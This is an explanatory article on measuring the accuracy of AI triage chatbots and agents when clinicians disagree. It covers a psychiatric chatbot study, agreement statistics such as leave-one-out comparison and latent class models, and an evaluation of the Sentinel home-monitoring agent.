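The psychiatric study used many more scenarios and more independent judges. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression and danger to the patient's children. GPT-5.4 wrote one vignette at each of four urgency levels for every combination, for a total of 112. The levels resembled those in the ChatGPT Health test, except that B meant an assessment within a week. GPT-5.4 reviewed the vignettes in a separate call, and one of the psychiatrists checked all of them and rejected none. Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote each case as a message from the patient or a relative.

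The researchers also had 50 clinicians rate the vignettes, with five to eight ratings for each. Microsoft, which employs two of the researchers, paid for the ratings. Two clinicians who rated the same vignette agreed 63.1% of the time (kappa 0.502). Licence checks confirmed that the raters were clinicians, but only one was recorded as a psychiatrist, and the specialty of 38 was unknown or unspecific. The raters spent an average of 1.7 minutes on each vignette. More specialised or less hurried raters might have agreed more.

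The researchers called a vignette clear if at least 75% of its raters chose the same level. They called it an edge case if it wasn't clear and at most one rating fell outside two adjacent levels. This gave 62 clear cases, 48 edge cases and two that were neither. With so few raters, chance affects the sorting. If 70% of all clinicians would put a vignette in level D, it has a 42% chance of being called clear with a panel of six, because at least five of the six must choose D.

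Fifteen chatbots answered the cases in spring 2026. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers for five of them, judged against the clinicians' ratings, with the number of vignettes in brackets.

| Model | A (18) | A/B (14) | B (6) | B/C (19) | C (9) | C/D (15) | D (29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 93 | 67 | 79 | 78 | 100 | 97 |
| Grok-4 | 78 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 85 |
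| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 86 | 33 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61 | 64 | 0 | 74 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 | 71 | 17 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 69 |

All 15 chatbots scored 100% on the edge cases between C and D, and ChatGPT Health had scored 99.5%. These cases are easy because either answer counts as correct. Random guessing would get half of the edge cases and a quarter of the clear ones right, and always answering D would get every case between C and D right. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick differed only on the clear emergencies, where GPT-5.4 recognised all 29 and Llama 4 Maverick missed nine. Testing whether a chatbot misses emergencies therefore requires many cases for which clinicians accept only the top level.

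GPT-5.4 missed no emergencies, but it often over-triaged other cases. It put none of the six clear B cases in level B and only a third of the clear C cases in level C. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more.

The clinicians' ratings also changed which answers counted as errors. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency responses (5.5%) when judged against the levels the researchers had ordered, and 35 of 430 (8.1%) when judged against the clinicians' clear ratings. Both keys classed 24 vignettes as emergencies, and the under-triage rate for these was 4.8%. Most of the difference came from five vignettes the clinicians considered emergencies although the researchers had ordered a lower level. The chatbots answered C in 18 of 75 responses to these (24%). The original key had scored those answers as correct wherever the ordered level was C.

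Most disagreements concerned where to draw the line between levels. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency (rank correlations with the ordered levels were 0.79 to 0.87), but their accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. A relabelling rule worked out for each chatbot, such as reading its C as a B, raised mean accuracy from 51% to 68% on newly worded messages about the same patients, and no chatbot recognised fewer emergencies. The rules have not been tested on new patients. Still, if the borders between levels are conventions, a low score against an answer key may mean that a chatbot follows a different convention, which is easier to correct than an inability to tell who is more ill.

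The study also bears on the dispute about forced choice. In a second run, the researchers removed the letters and asked for one sentence of advice, which another model converted into a level. The chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies, up from 94.4%, and overall accuracy rose from 53% to 59%. Removing the forced choice made a modest difference here, much smaller than the jump from 0 to 100% on the Sydney team's asthma case. Converting the advice also added uncertainty, because two human coders who read the same sentences agreed with each other on 82.6% of them and with the model's coding on 81.6%.

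Clinicians agreed with a chatbot 58.2% of the time and with one another 63.1% of the time. The clinicians read a short summary, while the chatbots read messages of about 560 words that were meant to contain every relevant fact. This difference may explain part of the gap.

### Two tests from November 2026

Recent studies add large numbers of real cases to the vignettes, and these cases also need an answer key. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested 16 decision models, which assign a probability to each triage category instead of writing a reply, so there is no free text to interpret. The best models were correct on 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases. On 10,000 real cases, the best agreement with an existing triage algorithm was 56.1%.

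Bontrup rightly describes the second figure as agreement rather than accuracy. The drop from 72.1% to 56.1% may come from messier cases or from the change of key, and the two figures alone can't show which. Bontrup concludes that decision models should not replace triage programs but could shorten their questionnaires. The best model distinguished emergencies from other cases with an AUC of 0.87, using only basic details, risk factors and answers about warning signs. If a 5% error rate were acceptable, it could determine early for about half of users whether they had an emergency.

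*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) rates a triage tool on 13 dimensions instead of giving it a single score. These include whether it asked enough questions, whether its recommendation was appropriate and whether patients could understand it. Two critical-care clinicians scored two tools from 1 to 6 on each dimension for 40 vignettes drawn from hospital records. One tool was GPT-5.2 with written instructions, and the other used a statistical model and fixed yes/no questions to set the urgency level.

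The researchers also compared both tools with the Emergency Severity Index level that a nurse had recorded for 10,030 patients.

| | GPT-5.2 with instructions | Statistical model with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation appropriate, mean score out of 6 | 5.35 | 4.25 |
| Same level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Less urgent than the nurse | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| More urgent than the nurse | 29.5% | 27.4% |
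| Most common level on repeated runs, mean share | 85% | 100% |

The rule-based tool always gave the same patient the same level, but it agreed with the nurses less often. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee a good match with the reference, let alone a correct answer.

Heerschap and colleagues warn that when a tool disagrees with the nurse, the tool is not necessarily wrong. The nurses could see the patients and knew their vital signs, but the tools had no access to either. This probably matters most at level 1, where a nurse may see at a glance that a patient is barely breathing. GPT-5.2 rated 67.1% of level 1 patients as less urgent than the nurse did, nearly always by one level. Every patient in the comparison was later admitted to hospital, and nurses had assigned only 43 of them to level 4 or 5. The test therefore couldn't show whether either tool can safely tell people to stay at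 home, a main purpose of an app for patients.

Written cases can also leave out symptoms that a triage tool asks about. In the 40 vignettes, when the rule-based tool asked about a symptom that the hospital notes didn't mention, the simulated patient answered "no". Overall, 78% of its answers were negative, and nobody could tell how many of those symptoms had really been absent. The simulated patient for GPT-5.2 could say that it didn't know. To evaluate a conversation, a tester has to decide in advance what the patient will say about everything the vignette leaves out.

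Rating several dimensions separately shows where a tool is weak. Both tools scored lowest on asking enough questions, on diagnosis and on the triage recommendation itself. A single average would have obscured this because both tools wrote clearly. But each dimension needs its own judges, who may also disagree. Clinicians' scores for the tools' communication were almost unrelated to those of two graduate students standing in for patients (correlations of 0.13 and −0.12). The clinicians also knew which tool they were rating and had read its recommendation before judging it, so a score of 5.35 is weaker evidence than independent agreement on the urgency level.

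### What high agreement on a key can mean

The three physicians in the ChatGPT Health study reached a kappa of 0.90, and the 50 clinicians in the psychiatric study reached 0.502. The gap between these figures doesn't show how much more trustworthy the first key is, because the subject matter and the rating conditions differed. The three physicians were co-authors who had the same guidelines to refer to and could give two levels when unsure. The 50 clinicians worked alone, had only the definitions of the levels and had to choose one.

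Easy cases can raise overall agreement. If clinicians agree 98% of the time on 50 obvious cases and 50% of the time on 10 borderline ones, their overall agreement is 90%. In the psychiatric study, clinicians agreed less on vignettes written for the two middle levels than on those for the top and bottom. Nurses using the emergency scales show a similar pattern.

Shared guidance can have the same effect on hard cases. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) built a telephone triage system that selects one of the commercial guidelines nurses use and works through its questions. They tested it on 566 expert-validated synthetic scenarios, designed to test specific guideline questions. The system's accuracy was 0.95, compared with 0.47 for a language model asked directly. This result is valuable to a service that has already adopted the guidelines, because it shows that the system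 can follow them. But the score can't reveal mistakes in the guidelines, because the system repeats any mistakes they contain.

The physicians who judged ChatGPT Health also shared a source, a set of guidelines from many professional societies, so the key reflects more than three people's opinions. But many of these guidelines are about diagnosing and treating a known condition, and somebody still had to translate them into four letters for a person at home who doesn't know the diagnosis. One of the three raters had also chosen which guidelines the others would read.

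Agreement is better evidence of a real consensus if doctors reach it without the shared material. For the asthma case, researchers could show both versions to 20 emergency doctors who had not seen the guidelines or the published key, and let them choose one level or two. If 18 of them accepted only level D for the symptom-only version, it would be hard to attribute ChatGPT Health's 15 failures on that version to one panel's interpretation. If half of them also accepted C, the case should be classed as an edge case, like appendicitis, and the 15 failures would no longer count toward the headline result.

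## Comparing a system with clinicians when no answer is settled

If emergency doctors split evenly over whether an asthma attack can wait a day, a tester can keep all their answers without deciding which half is right, and check whether the system agrees with the doctors about as well as they agree with one another. Several methods do this. They require independent ratings of each case, usually three or more, but no answer key, so they can't show that a system's answers are correct.

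### Leaving one clinician out

Testers sometimes score both the clinicians and the system against the majority vote of all the clinicians. This favours the clinicians, because each clinician's own vote counts towards the reference. Leave-one-out comparison removes this advantage in three steps.

1. Set one clinician aside and use the majority answer of the others as the reference.
2. Score that clinician and the system against this reference, on the same cases.
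3. Repeat for every clinician and compare the paired scores.

*Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 604 recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Five to seven specialists had checked each recording for status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure that needs immediate treatment. The algorithm came from Ceribell, a company whose staff were among the researchers. The table covers the five specialists who read every recording.

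| Specialist left out | Positive recordings | Specialist's sensitivity | Algorithm's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 100% |

Specialist 1's sensitivity was 75% when the reference included that specialist's own vote. Removing a specialist's vote also changed how many recordings counted as positive. There were eight when all the specialists voted, but only three without specialist 4, who diagnosed the condition most readily. Removing one specialist left an even number of voters, and ties counted as negative.

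The algorithm's lead in sensitivity is uncertain because there are so few positives that a single recording can change sensitivity by 33 percentage points. The evidence that it raises more false alarms is stronger. When judged against the vote of all the specialists, it detected seven of the eight positive recordings and raised about 36 false alarms.

The main drawback of the method is that it discards cases on which the remaining clinicians disagree. With three clinicians, a case has a reference only if the other two agree. In the example of the man with chest pain, 60% of nurses put him in level 3, 30% in level 2 and 10% in level 4. Two nurses agree on patients like him only 46% of the time, so the tester would discard more than half of these cases. On the rest, a system that always answers "level 3" would score 78% and the third nurse 53%, compared with 60% and 46% against a single nurse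 on all the cases. Each clinician is also scored on a different set of cases, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

A tester can keep some of these cases by using the median of the remaining ratings instead of their majority. *ConfTriage* (2026), a study of lung nodules, does this with readers' ratings of how likely a nodule is to be cancer, though it still drops nodules whose median rating falls in the middle of the scale. On a triage scale, the median of three nurses' ratings is always one of the levels, so the tester can keep every case.

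### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. They designed the test for researchers who want a language model to replace human annotators, the people who label data. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases. It keeps disputed cases by giving credit for partial agreement.

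Suppose nurses A and B assign a patient to level 3, C assigns level 2, D assigns level 4, and the system assigns level 3. With C left out, the system matches two of the other three nurses and C matches none, so the system scores higher than C on this case. With A left out, the system and A each match one of the other three, so they tie.

For each nurse, let ρₛ be the share of cases on which the system does at least as well as the nurse, and ρₙ the share on which the nurse does at least as well as the system. Ties count towards both. The system beats that nurse if the data show, beyond what chance would explain, that

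ρₛ > ρₙ − ε

where ε is an allowance for the system's lower cost. The system passes if it beats at least half of the nurses, after a correction for running several tests at once.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, because experts are expensive. Ties cancel out, so a system could lose to a nurse on 25 cases in 100, win on only 10 and still pass, given enough cases. That margin is generous when errors delay treatment, though it may be fair for labelling restaurant reviews. The choice of ε also largely determines the result. In experiments on ten datasets, none of them about triage, nearly all models passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A triage tester should fix ε in advance and justify it by the harm of errors as well as the money saved.

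The test can also give misleading results when some scores are used far more often than others. In one dataset, people rated the factual consistency of summaries and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model that also gave the top score nearly always, did at least as well as the left-out annotator on 87% of cases, while other models did so on about 45%. A triage system could do well in the same way by putting almost everyone in the middle levels and rarely using level 1. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight.

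Calderon and colleagues also prove that a system that always gives the annotators' majority answer would get a perfect ρₛ. The test therefore rewards agreement with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. It is also easier to pass when the annotators are careless, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with one another.

### Replacing one clinician with the system

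Radiologists face a similar problem when they want to replace a scan with a faster one and have no surgery or biopsy to check it against. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard method*, recommend testing for interchangeability. The tester first measures how often two readers agree when both use the current method, then how often they agree when one of them uses the new method. For triage, the individual equivalence index would be

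P(clinician agrees with clinician) − P(system agrees with clinician)

An index of zero means that replacing a clinician with the system does not change agreement. In *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020) calculated a confidence interval for the index by redrawing their sample of patients 1,000 times. The tester chooses the largest acceptable loss of agreement beforehand, and the whole interval must lie below it.

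In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, clinicians agreed with one another 63.1% of the time. If a system agreed with them 59% of the time, its index would be the difference, 4.1 percentage points. That would be within a five-point limit, but the index's interval would probably extend past the limit, because the interval for the clinicians' agreement alone runs from 58.5% to 67.9%.

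High agreement with the current method is not enough to show that a new method is interchangeable with it. *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests* (Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen, 2014) describes a semi-automated measurement of heart-valve size that agreed with the manual one in 87.6% of cases. Replacing an expert's manual measurement with it would still have increased disagreement by 1.7 to 12.2%.

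When clinicians score urgency from 0 to 100, a tester can use squared differences instead of matches. *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow*, a study of software that measures heart ultrasound scans, uses the formula

IEC = (*Q*ₛ − *Q*ₙ) / (*Q*ₙ / 2)

where *Q*ₛ is the mean squared difference between the system and a human expert, and *Q*ₙ is the same quantity for two human experts. Zero again means that the system differs from the experts as much as they differ from one another. If the experts' errors are independent and equally large, a system that always gave their long-run average score would reach −1.

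Like any overall agreement figure, the index does not account for the direction of disagreements, so a system that chose less urgent care every time it disagreed with clinicians could still score zero. Omoumi and Obuchowski require both the frequency and the types of disagreement to be similar. A triage study should compare disagreements towards more urgent care and towards less urgent care separately.

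The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label all the cases, which rarely happens in a hospital where nurses work in shifts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a test similar to interchangeability. It repeatedly draws a sample of cases with three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the system's answer. The system passes if the replacement does not increase disagreement by more than a chosen margin, 10% by default. The test corrects disagreement for chance agreement, as kappa does.

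Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 95 with the best of several prompts, although some of that increase may come from having more chances to pass. Success depended mainly on the task, so a pass in one kind of triage is weak evidence that a model would pass in another. The test also uses the whole pool of raters, so a system can pass while disagreeing badly with a small group such as children's nurses.

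*Discrepancy Ratio* (Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, 2020) also compares a model's disagreement with experts to the experts' disagreement with each other. The simplest such ratio divides the first disagreement rate by the second. If a system agreed with the psychiatric study's clinicians 59% of the time, its disagreement rate would be 41%, compared with 36.9% between clinicians. The ratio would be 41 / 36.9, or 1.11, so the system and a clinician would disagree 11% more often than two clinicians did.

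Daks and colleagues report that their models outperformed the best human experts on two medical imaging tasks. However, a low ratio is weak evidence of better judgement, because a system can get one by always picking the most common answer. For example, a system that always puts the man with chest pain in level 3 has a ratio of 40 / 54, or 0.74.

All these comparisons assume that the clinicians' current level of agreement is worth preserving. If nurses agree with one another on only 40% of cases, a system that agrees with them on 40% passes. A system that avoids a mistake all the nurses make will agree with them less often, and may fail as a result.

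### How many clinicians a system is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, express a system's performance as a number of people. Its rater equivalence, also called survey equivalence, is the size of the smallest panel whose combined answer predicts another clinician's answer as well as the system does. To find it, the tester holds out one rating per case as the target, combines one, two or more of the others into a panel answer, and scores each panel size against the target. Plotting these scores by panel size gives a power curve, and the rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the system's score.

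For the man with chest pain, one nurse matches another 46% of the time. A panel of two nurses also matches a nurse outside the panel 46% of the time if a coin toss settles their disagreements, and a panel of three does so 49% of the time. A system that also scored 49% would have a rater equivalence of three. A system that always answered "level 3" would score 60%, which no panel can beat, so its rater equivalence would be infinite on patients like him.

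Measuring the value of a large panel takes many ratings per case. Five nurses per case, for example, allow panels of at most four. Resnick and colleagues reanalysed a program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, where 10 to 20 people had rated each comment. The program was worth 4.24 raters, or 7.63 after they adjusted its probabilities to match how often people saw an attack. A program that judged the credibility of news was worth 0.48 raters, so asking one person about every other story would have been slightly more informative.

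The result also depends on how the tester combines the panel's ratings. In a third dataset, people chose between pairs of pictures from Reddit, and the "system" was the site's own vote count. It was worth 2.39 raters when Resnick and colleagues combined the panel's answers with the best available method, and 11.41 when they used the raw share of votes as a probability. Using the raw share treats one vote as near certainty, so small panels score poorly and the system seems to match a larger panel than it should. The better method estimates probabilities from other cases. For example, if two "urgent" ratings and one "non-urgent" were followed by a fourth "urgent" rating 90% of the time, it predicts a 90% probability of "urgent".

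Resnick and colleagues also argue against using a majority vote to score triage systems. Suppose nurses are unanimous on 20 of 100 patients and split 55 to 45 between two urgency levels on the other 80.

| | Unanimous cases correct | Divided cases matching the majority | Score against the majority | Mean score against single nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 90% | 54% |
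| System B | 20 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 84% | 62% |

System A scores higher against the majority vote, although it gets half of the obvious cases wrong. If each answer is instead scored against one nurse at a time and the scores are averaged, system B comes out ahead, because an answer that every nurse rejects lowers the average more than one that 55% reject. People and systems need to be scored against the same target, because a system scored against the majority would have an advantage over a nurse scored against another nurse.

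On this account, averaging over single raters is right if disagreement reflects legitimate differences of opinion or if obvious mistakes are worse than borderline ones. Resnick and colleagues find no justified method when a true answer exists, nobody can observe it, and a mistake does the same harm however obvious it was. They consider such cases uncommon, but triage is close to being one. There is a true rate of heart attacks among men like the one with chest pain, but nobody can observe the harm of making one of them wait. A missed heart attack also does the patient the same harm whether or not most nurses would have missed it.

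### Scoring against the spread of opinion

A tester can treat the correct label as uncertain instead of choosing one answer or one rater. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) did this at Google in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, using photographs of 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they suspected in each patient by likelihood. The usual method combined these rankings into one top diagnosis and scored AI models on whether their three suggestions included it.

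Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, all compatible with the dermatologists' lists. The top diagnosis could differ from one set to the next. A model's uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is the share of these top diagnoses that its suggestions include, averaged over all patients.

In one case, six dermatologists were divided among several conditions, mainly melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. AI models A and B both suggested haemangioma, but only B also suggested melanoma. If haemangioma were the only accepted answer, both models would be right. With uncertain labels, A was right in 70% of the generated sets and B in all of them. A second statistical model gave 52% for A and 99% for B.

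At least a quarter of the cases had substantially uncertain labels. The usual scoring typically overstated accuracy, and even at a fixed level of trust in the dermatologists, accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points between the generated sets. Grouping conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear. This matters for triage because dermatologists who disagree about whether a growth is melanoma or harmless also disagree about how soon the patient should see a doctor.

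The size of the overstatement depends on how far testers choose to trust the dermatologists. With unlimited trust, the adjusted score is the same as the ordinary one. Stutz and colleagues therefore report results for a range of trust levels. Their method also assumes that the dermatologists err independently.

When a triage system gives probabilities, a simpler version scores its forecast against each clinician's vote. If two of five nurses put a patient in level 2 and three put him in level 3, this version compares the forecast with all five votes. Each vote counts as 1 for the chosen level and 0 for the rest. The Brier score for a vote is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and the vote across all levels, and lower is better.

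| Forecast | Score against the majority answer, level 3 | Mean score against the five nurses |
|---|---|---|
| 40% level 2, 60% level 3 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 5% level 2, 95% level 3 | 0.005 | 0.73 |
| 60% level 3, 40% level 5 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

The overconfident second forecast scores best by a wide margin against the majority answer, and the third scores as well as the first even though it gives a 40% chance to a level that no nurse chose. Scoring against all five votes corrects both problems. The Brier score still ignores the order of the levels, so a tester who wants to penalise level 5 more than level 4 needs a ranked version of it.

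Five votes also give only a rough estimate of what nurses in general think. If 60% of all nurses would choose level 3, a sample of five would split three to two in its favour only 35% of the time, so the method needs many cases. Even with a good forecast of nurses' opinions, someone must still choose one level for the patient, and a forecast that 40% of nurses would choose level 2 may be reason enough to hurry.

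### Estimating hidden levels from the ratings

Latent class models estimate patients' true urgency levels from the pattern of ratings. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a version for several raters in 1979. It assumes that every patient belongs to a hidden class, such as urgent or non-urgent, and that each rater has fixed error rates. It estimates the classes and error rates together.

1. Start with a guess at each patient's class, such as the majority vote.
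2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity, along with the share of urgent patients.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each patient is urgent, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with these probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

The output is an error rate for every rater and a probability for every patient. A tester can include the triage system as one of the raters.

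Let π be the share of urgent patients, and *Se* and *Sp* each nurse's sensitivity and specificity. If the nurses err independently within each class, the probability that nurses 1 and 2 say "urgent" and nurse 3 says "non-urgent" is

π · *Se*₁ · *Se*₂ · (1 − *Se*₃) + (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*₁)(1 − *Sp*₂) · *Sp*₃

Three nurses can produce eight such patterns. Their frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: π and two error rates for each nurse. Two nurses would supply only three numbers for five unknowns, so the simplest case needs three nurses. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to use only two raters by testing them on two groups of patients with different shares of urgent cases. The data then supply six numbers for six unknowns, but the raters must have the same error rates in both groups, which would be doubtful if one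 group came from a children's hospital.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are urgent, and each of three nurses has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. About 98 patients will get exactly two "urgent" votes, and 77 of them will be urgent. The model therefore assigns such a patient a 78% chance of being urgent, whereas a majority vote would label the patient "urgent".

The model's weak point is its assumption that the nurses' errors are independent. Suppose instead that 50 of the 200 urgent patients are old people with infections but no fever, and that all three nurses miss every one of them. Each nurse recognises 90% of the other 150. The nurses' true sensitivity is 67.5%, but the model would estimate it at about 90% and would estimate that only 15% of patients were urgent. It would classify the 50 old people as non-urgent, so a triage system that recognised them would seem to have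 raised 50 false alarms.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that three raters and two classes leave no spare information to test the assumption that the raters' errors are independent. With more raters, researchers can check whether different groups of raters give the same estimates, but agreement does not prove that the errors are independent. Other models, including those that *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares in simulations, allow for correlated errors. These models replace independence with assumptions about how the errors are related, which are also hard to check without a gold standard.

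The hidden class is harder to interpret if urgency is partly a value judgement. Suppose three nurses agree about every patient's risk, but one thinks a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious harm justifies hurrying, while the other two would hurry only if the chance were at least 1 in 200. The model can represent this difference only as error. The "true" classes are those that best explain the ratings, which here are the ones the two less cautious nurses would assign. The model would therefore probably give the cautious nurse a low specificity, and a triage system that used her threshold would also look inaccurate.

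Latent trait models suit this situation better. They place patients on a continuous hidden scale. A version with a separate cut-off for each rater can distinguish how risky a nurse thinks a patient is from how much risk she accepts. But no statistical model can determine which cut-off a hospital should use.

### What to call the result

The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, published in March 2007, reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard. A study that compares a new test with anything else should report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement".

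Positive and negative agreement use the same arithmetic as sensitivity and specificity. If nurses' opinions were the comparison in the table of 1,000 invented patients near the start, the system's 80% sensitivity would be called 80% positive agreement, and its 90% specificity would be called 90% negative agreement. The names change because the nurses may be wrong. Positive agreement also depends on whose "urgent" ratings are the denominator. The system agreed with 80% of the nurses' "urgent" ratings, but the nurses agreed with only 80 of the system's 170, or 47%.

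The guidance is not binding, and the FDA wrote it for tests with two possible results. A study of a five-level triage scale can follow the same principle by publishing the full table of ratings and describing differences between the system and clinicians as disagreements rather than errors. The method should still match the question the tester wants to answer.

| Method | Question it answers | When it misleads |
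|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out comparison | Does the system match the other clinicians as well as the left-out clinician does? | The tester discards many disputed cases |
| Alternative annotator test | Does it do so against at least half of the clinicians, allowing for cost? | The allowance is generous or the clinicians are careless |
| Interchangeability | How much agreement is lost if the system replaces one clinician? | Disagreements are equally frequent but more dangerous |
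| Discrepancy ratio | How large is system–clinician disagreement relative to disagreement between clinicians? | The system merely picks the most common answer |
| Rater equivalence | How many clinicians' combined opinion is the system worth? | The tester combines the panel's ratings badly |
| Scoring against the spread of opinion | Does the system predict how clinicians' opinions divide? | Few clinicians rated each case, or their shared opinion is wrong |
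| Latent class model | Which hidden levels and error rates would best explain the ratings? | Raters share errors or differ in the risk they accept |

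## An AI agent for home monitoring readings, examined step by step

In March 2026 AnsibleHealth, an American company that treats patients with several chronic illnesses, published an evaluation of Sentinel, its AI agent for sorting readings that patients take at home. The researchers say that triage has no definitive reference standard and that reasonable clinicians routinely disagree about it. To address this, they measure how well clinicians agree with each other, compare Sentinel with individual clinicians by leaving one out at a time, and have two physicians reassess the readings for which Sentinel rated urgency furthest above the clinicians' majority.

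Sentinel triages readings of blood pressure, pulse, oxygen level and weight. When a reading arrives, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) uses a set of 21 software tools to look up the patient's diagnoses, drugs, earlier readings and, about half the time, clinical notes. It then labels the reading "emergency", "urgent", "monitor" or "not an issue". The top two levels count as "actionable". Each reading takes about a minute and a half to process and costs 34 cents.

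Three physicians and three nurse practitioners rated 500 readings from 340 patients on the same four levels. Three of the six rated each reading, so each clinician rated 250 and the study collected 1,500 ratings. The clinicians could not see one another's answers or Sentinel's. Their screen showed the reading with 30 days of trends, the patient's diagnoses and hospital stays, a year of notes, and summaries of recent calls.

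### How far the clinicians agreed

| The three ratings | Readings | Agreeing pairs per reading | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 214 (42.8%) | 3 of 3 | 642 |
| Two against one | 253 (50.6%) | 1 of 3 | 253 |
| All different | 33 (6.6%) | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | – | 895 of 1,500 |

Two clinicians who rated the same reading therefore agreed 59.7% of the time. Each clinician also rated 20 of the readings repeatedly. The share of these that a clinician rated consistently ranged from 55% to 95%, with a mean of 75.8%. The individual figures are rough because a single reading changes a clinician's figure by five percentage points.

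The clinicians differed most over what counts as an emergency. One rated 0.8% of readings as emergencies (2 of 250), and another rated 16% (40 of 250). Their sets of readings overlapped heavily, so one clinician having sicker patients could not explain a 20-fold difference. They must have used very different thresholds for an emergency.

The clinicians had unlimited time, but the physicians' median was 7 to 12 seconds per reading and the nurse practitioners' was 24 to 28 seconds. Seven seconds is too short to read a year of notes, so part of the disagreement may come from how much of the file each clinician looked at.

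Sentinel gave the same level in all five runs on 83 of 100 readings. That makes it more consistent than three of the six clinicians and less consistent than the other three, although the paper describes it as more consistent than most of them. More than half of the 500 runs ended in "not an issue", and only 18 ended in "emergency", the equivalent of fewer than four readings at five runs each. The kappa between Sentinel's own runs for emergencies was 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 1.00, so its consistency on the level that matters most is still largely unknown.

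### Sentinel against the majority

The main analysis excludes the 33 readings for which all three clinicians chose different levels. Sentinel chose the majority's level for 324 of the other 467 (69.4%). A program that answered "not an issue" every time would have scored 51.8%. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.778. Sentinel over-triaged 105 readings and under-triaged 38.

Sentinel found 23 of the 24 readings that the majority called emergencies. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity starts at about 79%. Sentinel made 56 emergency calls in all, so 33 did not match the majority's rating. The majority called about 70% of those 33 readings urgent, one level down, and put the rest in the bottom two levels. Agreement was weaker in the middle of the scale, as it is for nurses. Sentinel matched the majority on 56% of the urgent readings and 44% of the "monitor" ones.

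Sentinel's average agreement with individual clinicians was 62.1%, slightly above the 59.7% agreement between clinicians. A single answer can match all three ratings of a reading when the clinicians are unanimous, two when they split two to one, and one when all three differ. Any system could therefore have matched at most 1,181 of the 1,500 ratings, or 78.7%.

The researchers then changed the reference from the majority's level to the highest level that any of the three clinicians had chosen, which let them keep all 500 readings. Sentinel's answers stayed the same. The counts in the second row follow from the published percentages and Sentinel's 166 actionable calls.

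| Reference | Actionable readings | Found | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (467 readings) | 104 | 92 | 12 | 52 | 88.5% | 85.7% |
| Highest rating (500 readings) | 175 | 140 | 35 | 26 | 80.0% | 92.0% |

Half of the 52 false alarms disappear because one clinician in three had also wanted action, and the misses nearly triple for the same reason. The researchers describe the second row as a sign of robustness, which seems generous given that sensitivity falls by more than eight points. A service that wants to act whenever any competent clinician would act should plan on 80% sensitivity, while one that would follow the majority can use the 88.5% figure.

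### 895 comparisons from 467 readings

The researchers then used leave-one-out comparison, scoring each clinician, and Sentinel, against the other two clinicians wherever those two agreed.

| Clinician left out | Comparisons | Emergencies: clinician | Emergencies: Sentinel | Actionable: clinician | Actionable: Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 154 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 25 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
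| Physician 2 | 135 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| Physician 3 | 153 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 16 of 26 | 23 of 26 |
| Nurse practitioner 1 | 161 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 16 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Nurse practitioner 2 | 149 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
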